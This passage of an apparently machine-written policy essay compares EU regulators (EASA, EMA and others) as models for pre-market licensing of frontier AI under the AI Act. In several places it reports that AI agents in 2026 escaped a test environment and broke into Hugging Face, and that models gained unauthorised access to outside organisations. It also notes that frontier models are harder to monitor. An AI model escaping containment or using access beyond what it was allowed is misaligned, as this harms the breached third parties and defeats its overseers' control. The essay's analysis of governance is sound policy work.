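# EMA, ECHA and ENISA as alternatives to EASA for governing frontier AI

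## How the EU controls products before sale, and what the AI Act requires of frontier models

The European Union controls dangerous products through several kinds of public body. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs itself. Scientific committees at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advise on new medicines, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides whether companies may sell them. Chemical companies send their own safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which also advises the Commission on authorising the most dangerous substances. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) drafts certification schemes for digital products, which other bodies apply.

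None of these agencies reviews frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs them, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. Some people who want stricter control propose requiring developers to get a licence from a public authority before releasing a frontier model. Most of these proposals draw on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. The European agencies have received less attention, and ECHA and ENISA hardly any.

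### Agencies and the moment of sale

An EU agency is a separate legal body that an EU regulation creates for a particular job. It has its own staff and director, and a management board on which member states usually hold most of the seats. Some agencies take binding decisions, but many only advise, partly because the EU courts limit how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency.

The EU chose to put the AI Office inside the Commission rather than make it a separate body. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways to build EU oversight of AI: inside the Commission, in an agency at arm's length from it, or in a hybrid of a Commission department and one or more agencies. The first option gives the Commission the most control, while an agency leaves it with less day-to-day management. Novelli and colleagues preferred the hybrid, which they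 considered the most robust.

Most EU product rules start to apply when a company places a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. A developer in California that opens a new model to European customers has placed it on the EU market, but a developer that uses a model only inside its own laboratory usually has not. This distinction matters for the events of summer 2026, described later in this section.

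Controls before sale vary a lot in strictness. For many ordinary products, the manufacturer runs the checks, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For riskier ones, a conformity assessment body (an accredited organisation, often private) must first test the product against a standard. The strictest form is pre-market authorisation, under which the company may not sell the product until a public authority approves it. Controls after sale include watching for harm, demanding documents, and ordering a company to fix or withdraw the product. They can draw on evidence from real use, but they take effect only after something has gone wrong. They also depend on withdrawal working, which is doubtful for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) thousands of people have already downloaded.

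"Before" and "after" is too coarse a distinction to separate the four agencies, since all of them work on both sides of the line. It helps to put the same questions to each design:

- Who produces the safety evidence? Usually the company does, but the law may dictate the tests or leave the company to choose them.
- Who checks it? This could be an agency's own engineers, a committee of national experts or a private laboratory. For a lot of products nobody checks unless there is a complaint.
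- Who decides? The expert who examines the evidence and the official who signs the permission may sit in different institutions, as they do for medicines.
- What happens after approval? A permission may last indefinitely, expire, or depend on further studies, and somebody has to collect the reports of harm.

### What the Act asks of the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has basic duties under the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language report on the start of enforcement, lists them from the Commission's guidance: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, have heavier duties.

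A model enters that category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Nobody can measure these directly, so Article 51 presumes them once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up by the Act, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. In 2024, Novelli and colleagues already thought the threshold was becoming outdated because smaller models were growing more capable. They also expected problems with the procedure that lets a provider contest its classification. The procedure guards against mistakes by the Commission, but a wealthy company can use it to delay the stricter rules, much as Zalando and Amazon went to court over their status under the EU's law on online platforms.

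A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The notice can therefore arrive during training. It serves only as early warning, and the provider does not have to wait for an answer.

Article 55 sets four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. These duties also apply to models published under an open licence, as Arab48 notes.

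The Act's requirements are rather general and don't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as an acceptable risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

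The Code's central document for each model is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer writes before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model and its capabilities, how the developer identified and tested the systemic risks, and what it did to reduce them. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must revise the report when the facts change, and must send an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

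This report looks much like the file that a drug company submits to EMA, but the AI Office uses it quite differently. The developer must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, and the Code allows a delay of up to 15 working days for the full version if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim one. So a frontier model can lawfully be on sale in Europe before any official has read the complete case for its safety.

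The four questions have these answers under the AI Act: the developer produces the evidence, outside evaluators check part of it, the AI Office may choose to check more, and the developer decides whether to release, with no authorisation required. Public authorities exercise their powers mostly after release. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should of course not put it on the market. Her remark, perhaps unintentionally, leaves to the company a judgement that the authority would make under pre-market authorisation.

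*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter objects that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In Uuk's account, the letter does not go as far as asking for a licence.

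### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's enforcement powers escalate. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, using the model's interface or source code. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

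Providers do not have to submit a model for evaluation and wait for the result before releasing it, and the AI Act generally does not regulate research and testing done before a model is placed on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the new powers as including evaluation "before release", which is easy to misread as such a requirement.

Just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. The European Parliament's press release on the final vote, *AI Act* (2026), records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The reform mostly concerns AI systems, the applications that people build with models. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, until 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside already regulated products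 until 2 August 2028. It also removes an overlap with the safety rules for machinery and gives the AI Office more responsibility for supervising systems that developers build on their own models.

The Omnibus also added an EU-wide ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on selling or using AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the ceiling for a frontier developer that breaches Article 55. The Omnibus kept the rules for frontier models in place but did not turn them into a licensing system. The Commission's first information requests, a few weeks later, were still based on Articles 53 and 55.

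### The first requests, and a dispute about testing

Those requests went out on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's date may be the better one because his firm represents model providers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen, in Polish, as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations because, she said, the models have become steadily harder to assess and evaluators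 need enough time.

The questions had become pressing that summer, after OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited, but not verified, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

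The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor.

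Virkkunen says that requests for information always come first and that the Commission may open investigations later, although some of the coverage already calls all this an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a frontier model under Article 92, restricted one, or fined anyone. Four months is a short time in EU enforcement, so this is weak evidence about how far the Commission will go, but it does show how much the Commission was finding out after the fact.

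The incidents also exposed a gap in what triggers the Act. The models were in testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but says they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading is broad, and no court has ruled on it. Placing a product on the market ordinarily means supplying it to customers, and a model that breaks out of a laboratory does not seem to fit that meaning.

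Medicines and aircraft law require separate permissions during development. A company needs authorisation to run a clinical trial, and a manufacturer needs a permit to fly a prototype. The AI Act has no counterpart for models in development. This comparison is an inference from the laws, but it matters for any proposal to copy an agency because a licence that applied only at the point of sale would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

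### Von der Leyen and the pace of the frontier

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen discussed the subject in her State of the Union address, the annual speech on the Commission's plans to the European Parliament. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports her warning that coming models would allow hacking on a scale European leaders had not thought possible, and that self-improving models could help build more capable versions of themselves. She cited the escaped agents as an early sign. She said the heads of the leading AI companies had themselves told the EU that it was time "to pace the frontier", and she saw no reason for governments to be vaguer about the danger than the companies.

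Her proposals were much milder than her diagnosis. The European Commission's list of initiatives from the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), includes a planned meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts", and continued work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. She announced no new agency or approval procedure, and gave no date for the meeting. Members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed reception, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), with sceptics pointing out that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe.

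That objection is weaker when applied to a licensing requirement than to a meeting. The EU cannot order a Californian company to train its models more slowly, but it can decide what that company sells to Europeans, as it already does with American aircraft and drugs through EASA and EMA. Von der Leyen's plan lets the pace depend on what the companies agree to, while pre-market authorisation would give a public authority a say in it, at least for European sales.

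## The EASA design: the agency issues the certificate itself

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019), EASA receives applications to certify aircraft designs, assesses them and issues the certificates itself, with no second institution confirming the result.

EASA also helps the Commission prepare the technical rules under Regulation 2018/1139, the main aviation safety law, and the Commission may not change their content without first coordinating with the agency. EASA issues the more detailed specifications on its own authority. It can't impose fines itself, but it can ask the Commission to impose them.

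### From application to certificate

A type certificate is EASA's decision that an aircraft design meets the safety requirements set for it. To get one, a manufacturer must show that it is competent to design aircraft. Under the rules in EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, its application describes the product, its intended use and the planned kinds of operation. The company adds a certification programme, which sets out the detailed design, its operating limits, the requirements the company thinks should apply, and how it proposes to show that the design meets each of them.

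EASA then fixes the certification basis, the list of requirements for this particular design. These are normally the specifications in force on the date of application, which for large aeroplanes come from the CS-25 code. An application for a large aeroplane stays valid for five years, so the company can design to fixed requirements, but newer ones may apply if the project overruns. If a design can't literally meet a specification, EASA can accept a different solution, provided that other features compensate and make it equally safe.

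Specifications describe the kind of aircraft that engineers already know how to build. For anything else, EASA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* requires them when the design has novel or unusual features, when the intended use is unconventional, or when experience or a newly identified hazard suggests that unsafe conditions may develop. The special conditions must make the product as safe as the existing specifications would. EASA used them on a large scale for electric air taxis, which take off vertically and fit neither the aeroplane rules nor the helicopter rules very well.

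Next, the company and EASA agree on the means of compliance, or how the company will show that the design meets each requirement. EASA's guidance has ten codes for these, including calculations, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests.

EASA does not check everything. For each group of tests and documents, it considers how likely a failure to comply would be to go unnoticed and how bad the consequences would be. The likelihood depends on how novel and complex the work is, and on the company's record. A technology counts as novel if it is new to the company, even if competitors have used it for years. The company proposes how closely EASA should look, but EASA decides and keeps the right to see any of the data.

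The company carries out the tests. These include flight tests and tests of how the structure withstands bird strikes and fatigue, according to the agency's overview *Aircraft certification*. A prototype needs a separate permit for flight tests. EASA's experts review documents in Cologne and watch some of the tests in person. This is the longest phase of the process.

Under Article 11 of the regulation, reproduced in EASA's *Section I* (2018), an applicant for a certificate must show that the design complies with the certification basis and has no feature that makes it unsafe or environmentally incompatible. The second condition covers problems that the listed requirements miss. If the applicant meets both conditions, EASA must issue the certificate. It does not consider whether Europe needs the aircraft, or weigh benefits against risks as a medicines regulator would. EASA can also issue a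 restricted type certificate for a design that falls short of the EU's essential requirements but is adequate for its intended use.

### Approving the company, and ordering repairs

A company normally shows its competence by holding a design organisation approval. The conditions, in EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, concern how the company works. One manager must be accountable for its design management system. The company needs a process for finding hazards and reducing the risks, and a system for reporting safety problems. The evidence must be independently checked before the company declares that a design complies, and another independent function must monitor whether the company follows the rules and its own procedures.

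The approval has no expiry date, but EASA can revoke it. EASA's investigators can enter the company's premises, copy documents and demand oral explanations. In return, the company can classify changes to a certified design as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. It can also earn the right to approve certain major changes that closely resemble earlier ones.

Once aircraft are flying, EASA can issue airworthiness directives, which order operators to act on an unsafe condition. The test is whether a deficiency makes an aircraft unsafe and the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others. The UK kept this test after leaving the EU, in the UK CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directives*, a directive applies directly in all the agency's member states, and anyone operating an affected aircraft must comply with it unless the authorities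 agree to an exception. EASA consults the public before issuing a directive if there is time.

In November 2025, EASA had to act on a fault in the Airbus A320 before the exact combination of factors behind it was clear. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark had suddenly lost height. Airbus's analysis pointed to a flight-control computer in which intense solar radiation could corrupt data, and EASA (2026) attributes the weakness to a software update. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act and EASA issued an emergency directive. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that the directive covered about 6,000 aircraft, which could not fly again without an unaffected computer. Most only had to return to the previous version of the software, which took a few hours at most according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble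 to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). About 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware.

Airbus (2025) said it had worked with the authorities to request the action. So EASA's speed owed a lot to Airbus investigating its own product and reporting what it found. The directive made the requested action mandatory for every airline concerned.

EASA can also ground an aircraft type. On 12 March 2019, two days after an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe. A separate EASA order, *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), extended the suspension to foreign airlines.

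### What AI governance could borrow

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new AI models should have to pass safety tests before release. He said AI models would resemble cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill if people design them badly. He didn't set out an aviation-style procedure, so the fuller case for one is an inference from the aviation rules.

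One attraction of EASA's design is that an agency outside the company decides whether a model can be released, a decision the AI Act leaves to the developer. The developer would still do most of the testing, but the agency would have to be satisfied with the evidence before the release, and it would be clearly accountable if it accepted weak evidence.

The early contact may matter as much as the final decision. In an aviation-style procedure, the notice that a developer already sends the Commission about a large training run would start a discussion between the developer and the agency about which dangerous capabilities to test for, how to test for them and what result the model needs. They would agree on this before anyone had seen the results, which would make it harder for the developer to choose tests that its model happens to pass. The agency could then use special conditions to add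 a requirement for a single model, such as one that can carry out long cyber operations on its own, without waiting for a change in the law.

Approving the developer looks like the most useful part of the EASA design, because it would apply during testing, when the Hugging Face attack began. The conditions of approval could cover how the developer contains models during testing, who checks its safety evidence internally and how staff report problems. The Code of Practice covers some of this, but no authority approves the developer as an organisation, so none can withdraw its approval.

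Directives would add less, because the Commission can already order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But AI lacks an established routine for following such orders, whereas airlines expect directives and know they can't fly without complying. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could go back to an earlier version faster than airlines can update 6,000 aircraft. Downloaded weights are harder to deal with, because nobody keeps a register of the copies as states do for aircraft.

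### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation engineers have agreed on how safe is safe enough, at least for technical failures. Under the rule for large aeroplanes, as the aviation training company Sassofia (2024) summarises it, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. "Extremely improbable" means a probability of about 10^-9 per flight hour, or once in a billion hours.

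The figure comes from a rough calculation. *AMJ25.1309*, the predecessor of EASA's present guidance, started from the accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of them. New designs should do no worse, so it limited all the systems together to one serious accident in ten million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. But nobody can check a design against that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft. *AMJ25.1309* therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 potential failure conditions that could prevent it from continuing to fly safely. Dividing 10^-7 equally among 100 conditions gives each of them a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

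According to Sassofia, a failure this unlikely should not occur during the entire operational life of all the aeroplanes of one type. The arithmetic roughly supports this. Aviation Week counts about 9,900 A320-family aircraft in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year (an assumed figure), the fleet would take more than 33 years to reach a billion hours.

No test programme could demonstrate such a rate, since one aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates and redundancy. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can control the aircraft, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10, which is within the limit, but this calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent.

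AI models have no comparable figure, and it isn't clear what one would measure. The flight hour is a sensible unit because every passenger is exposed to much the same risk for as long as the flight lasts. A model may answer a homework question or work for days as an agent inside a company's network, and a failure rate per answer would be a poor measure of the danger of either. There is also no long accident record to start from, and no agreed list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The figure of 100 for aeroplanes was arbitrary, but it was based on knowledge of what their systems do.

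The calculation would also fail. People who want to misuse a model search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, so the failure rate depends on how hard they try, whereas solar radiation isn't aimed at the weakest computer. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so when one copy supervises another, nobody can multiply two small probabilities the way the engineers did for the two computers.

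Aviation has a milder version of this problem with software. Engineers generally don't assign a failure probability to software errors, and instead require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would do more harm. An AI regulator could copy that approach, but it is a standard for careful work, and the A320 update shows that such work can still miss a fault.

### Where the aviation model fits badly

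EASA can take binding decisions partly because much is settled before a company applies. Its specifications must be detailed enough to tell applicants what they need to do to get a certificate. The AI Act has nothing so precise. An agency that certified frontier models today would have to decide for itself how much risk Europeans should accept. That is largely a political question, and the EU courts might not let lawmakers delegate it to an agency. The lack of precise standards is less of a problem for company approvals and orders to fix a model, because an authority can tell that a developer has no independent check on its safety evidence without knowing what probability of disaster is acceptable.

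Special conditions don't fill the gap either, because they work by reference to the safety of existing products. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply the 10^-9 figure to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. That target came from airliners. For a frontier model, nearly every requirement would be a special condition, with no established level of safety to match.

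A general-purpose model is also hard to certify because its intended use is so broad. An aircraft manufacturer applies for certification for particular kinds of operation, and EASA can judge the design against those. The developer of a general-purpose model sells it for almost any purpose, and customers keep finding uses that nobody tested.

Critics could also object that aviation has slower product cycles than frontier AI. Developers can replace a model several times within the five years for which an application to certify a large aeroplane stays valid. The small number of aircraft manufacturers is a much weaker objection, because frontier AI has few developers too (the Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies).

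Europe would also have to do more of the work itself than it does in aviation. EASA validates the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certificates for American aircraft under a bilateral agreement, instead of certifying the aircraft from scratch. This saves EASA a great deal of work, but it carries risks, since EASA had accepted the 737 MAX in this way before the type's two fatal crashes. Most leading AI developers are American, but the United States has no authority that certifies frontier models, so a European agency would have no US certificate to validate.

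## The EMA design: a scientific committee advises and the Commission authorises

EASA can decide alone largely because its specifications settle most questions before a company applies. Medicines law can't work that way, because regulators have to weigh each drug's benefits against its risks. A cancer drug, for example, may seriously harm some patients and still be worth selling. The EU divides this job between a scientific committee at EMA, which gives an opinion, and the European Commission, which takes the legal decision after consulting the member states. That makes EMA an interesting model for frontier AI, where the acceptable level of risk is largely a political question.

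The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) governs the procedure. Lawyers call it centralised because one application leads to one marketing authorisation, the Commission's permission to sell a medicine throughout the EU. A refusal bans the medicine from sale in every member state.

### What the company has to bring

Most medicines never go through EMA, because national authorities can approve them. The centralised procedure is compulsory for the newest and most complicated ones. The European Commission's *Authorisation procedures* lists medicines made with biotechnology, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances against AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders and diabetes. The annex to the regulation adds some further conditions, such as viral diseases. Companies may also choose the procedure for other new active substances, significant innovations, or medicines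 whose EU-wide authorisation would be in patients' interest. An AI equivalent of EMA would need a similar filter, and the AI Act already has a rough one in its threshold of 10^25 operations.

Years before applying for authorisation, a company can ask EMA for scientific advice on its trials, such as which patients to include, what to compare the medicine with and which outcome to measure. The advice binds neither side. EASA's arrangement is firmer, since the agency and the manufacturer agree in advance how the company will show compliance. Both have much the same purpose, which is to keep a company from finding out too late, for instance after a four-year trial, that it measured the wrong thing.

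The application is a dossier on how the company makes the medicine and what it found in laboratory studies, animal studies and clinical trials. The company runs or pays for nearly all of this work and is legally responsible for the accuracy of the data. It also pays EMA a fee.

Under Article 12 of the regulation, the Commission must refuse authorisation if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. EMA therefore does not have to prove that a medicine is dangerous, because serious doubt about the evidence is enough for refusal. Under the AI Act, the burden of proof falls on the Commission, at least in practice, because a model goes on sale unless the Commission builds a case for restricting it.

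### 210 days on a clock that stops

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) carries out the assessment. Each member state appoints one member, and the committee can add a few experts. For each application, it picks one member as rapporteur to lead the assessment, and normally another as co-rapporteur. They usually work for national medicines agencies, and teams at those agencies do most of the reading. EMA's own staff organise and support the work.

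The two teams assess the dossier separately and each write a report, so one can catch what the other missed. By law, the scientific analysis lasts at least 80 days unless both rapporteurs finish sooner. Meanwhile, two members of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which assesses the safety of medicines in use, examine the company's plan for managing risks after approval. Other CHMP members check the rapporteurs' reasoning as peer reviewers. The committee can also have an official laboratory test the product, or send national inspectors to the factory without warning.

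According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the CHMP combines all this by day 120 into a single report with a list of questions for the company. The company usually has three months to reply, and the clock on the time limit stops until it does. When the answers arrive, the rapporteurs update their report, both committees review it, and by day 180 the CHMP usually sends a shorter list of outstanding issues. The clock stops again for about a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its application in front of the committee. The CHMP can also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients at this stage.

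The committee must give its opinion by day 210. EMA says an assessment usually takes about a year once clock stops, the pauses for companies to answer questions, are included. It can take much longer. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the average medicine spent more time in clock stops than under assessment. Companies had been asking for extra time to answer, and EMA has since become stricter about granting it.

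AI governance has nothing like the clock stop, under which a drug company that answers badly delays its own product. A company whose product is already on the market loses very little by answering slowly. When the AI Office found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient in the summer of 2026, it had to send formal requests while both companies went on selling their models.

The opinion covers whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant for, and under what conditions doctors should use it. The CHMP may ask for further studies after approval. It can also recommend a conditional marketing authorisation, a renewable one-year permission for a medicine with incomplete data. Members usually agree, but if they don't, the majority view becomes the opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting views with the names of the members who hold them. EMA also publishes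 its assessment reports, without commercially confidential details, and the reasons for every refusal. If a company withdraws its application before the committee gives an opinion, EMA publishes the company's reasons.

A company that gets a negative opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to give its grounds. The CHMP appoints new rapporteurs, who have another 60 days to re-examine the opinion. They consider only the points the company raises and only data that existed when the committee first decided, so a company with results from a new trial must submit a new application. This prevents companies from treating the first round as practice and bringing better evidence to the appeal.

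### The Commission and the member states

The CHMP's opinion goes to the Commission within 15 days. The Commission then has another 15 days to draft a decision, which it sends to the member states' representatives in the Standing Committee on Medicinal Products for Human Use. They have 22 days to send written observations, or as few as five in an urgent case. After the Standing Committee gives its opinion, the Commission has 15 days to take the final decision. These periods add up to 67 days, the limit the Commission gives for the whole stage.

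The representatives decide by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If they reject the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it, but can take it to an appeal committee. If a government raises an important scientific question that the CHMP did not address, the file goes back to EMA. An authorisation lets a company sell its medicine, but each country still decides whether its health system will pay for it.

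The Commission rarely departs from the CHMP's opinion, and when it does, it must attach a detailed explanation. This requirement is probably the most useful feature of the EMA design for frontier AI. Suppose a committee found that a developer had not shown its model's safeguards to be reliable, but the Commission wanted to approve the model anyway, perhaps to help a European company or avoid a trade dispute with Washington. Under EMA's rules, the Commission would have to disagree publicly with a published scientific opinion. If one office both examined the evidence and made the decision, the same political pressure could soften the technical findings before anyone outside saw them.

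The AI Office is such an office because it sits inside the Commission. The Act's Scientific Panel could conceivably take the CHMP's role, but at present it advises and raises alerts, and it has no network of national agencies to read submissions.

Dividing the roles also makes it easier to avoid blame. If an approved model caused a disaster, the committee could say that it had only given advice, and the Commission could say that it had followed the science. An agency like EASA, which makes the decision itself, could not shift the blame this way.

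### The reform of December 2026

The EU has just rewritten these rules in a reform that *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, calls the most far-reaching since 2004. The Commission proposed it on 26 April 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, the EU published the texts on 3 December and they enter into force on 23 December, but most of the rules will apply only from December 2028. The procedure described above continues until then.

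The CHMP's time limit will fall from 210 to 180 days. EMA's five scientific committees for human medicines will become two, the CHMP and the PRAC. The committee for children's medicines, for example, will no longer be a separate body. EMA expects the simpler structure to make the shorter deadline possible and to free experts to advise companies earlier. Both committees will include more patients and health professionals. Marketing authorisations, which now last five years before their first renewal, will normally have no expiry date.

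The Commission's proposal would have shortened its own stage as well, from 67 to 46 days. EMA's *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (2024), a set of slides on that proposal, puts the combined saving at 51 days, from 277 to 226. That is useful, but experience in 2022 suggests that a company with weak answers can easily lose more than 51 days in a clock stop.

The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), extends mandatory use of the centralised procedure to any medicine with a new active substance, whatever disease it treats. Its preamble also calls for scientific advice that is more in-depth and more tailored to the particular product.

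The part most obviously relevant to AI applies immediately and will let the Commission set up a regulatory sandbox at EMA's suggestion. In the sandbox, companies develop a medicine that the ordinary rules can't accommodate, while authorities supervise them directly and test adapted requirements. The most experienced product regulators in Europe evidently still expect products that don't fit their procedure. A frontier-model authority would normally be dealing with such products, at least at first.

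### Why an "FDA for AI" would look different in Europe

Unlike EMA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the usual model for AI proposals, both examines the evidence and makes the decision. Its own doctors, statisticians and chemists review the application, and its officials sign the approval. It often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a difficult case, but it can ignore the result.

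The FDA also gets involved earlier. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send its plans to the agency, which has 30 days to stop the trial. EMA cannot stop trials, because national authorities authorise them in the EU. FDA reviewers also often rerun the statistics from raw patient data, while the CHMP has traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses.

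The FDA's independence has limits. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency when it wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. So politicians can intervene in both systems, but in the EU their involvement is a regular step with a deadline.

An "FDA for AI" usually means a single expert body that can examine a model and refuse to approve it. Among the EU's agencies, EASA is closer to that than EMA is. An AI regulator modelled on EMA would be rather different, with experts spread across national capitals and the Commission in Brussels making the final decision.

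### The case for drug-style approval

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that AI companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he made the proposal on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He compared it to the requirement that drug companies convince the FDA first, and estimated the cost of doing so at roughly $1 billion. Financial Express quotes him as calling a similar test "the very least we should have for AI".

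In that form, the proposal concerns only safety. A month later, Hinton seems to have gone further. According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, he told the British press in an interview published on 3 November that he wanted an international authority modelled on drug control. Under his proposal, companies would submit evidence for comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms. That is much closer to what the CHMP does, and much harder to carry out for AI. Hinton did not describe a procedure, at least in these accounts, so the details have to come from others.

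*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares foundation models (roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models) mainly with the FDA's Class III medical devices, its highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers. It considers the models at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It argues against relying on one examination at the end of development. In its view, the FDA works because it sees evidence throughout a product's development, can demand more, and makes the developer prove safety at each approval gate. It recommends that AI regulators have the same access, funded by industry fees.

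Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a version of the idea for the largest AI projects only. A developer would need two main approvals, one before a large training run and one before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. These correspond roughly to the permissions a drug company needs to run a clinical trial and to sell a drug. The training approval has become more important since the Hugging Face attack, because it would let a regulator set conditions for how the developer contains the model during testing. In a close copy of the European medicines system, however, national authorities would approve the training and the Commission would approve the release.

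Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. A developer might deploy a model without permission. The regulator has to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, and it needs experiments reliable enough to show that a model meets that standard. It must also keep clearly safe models out of the approval process and limit its cost.

### Approval as a way of producing knowledge

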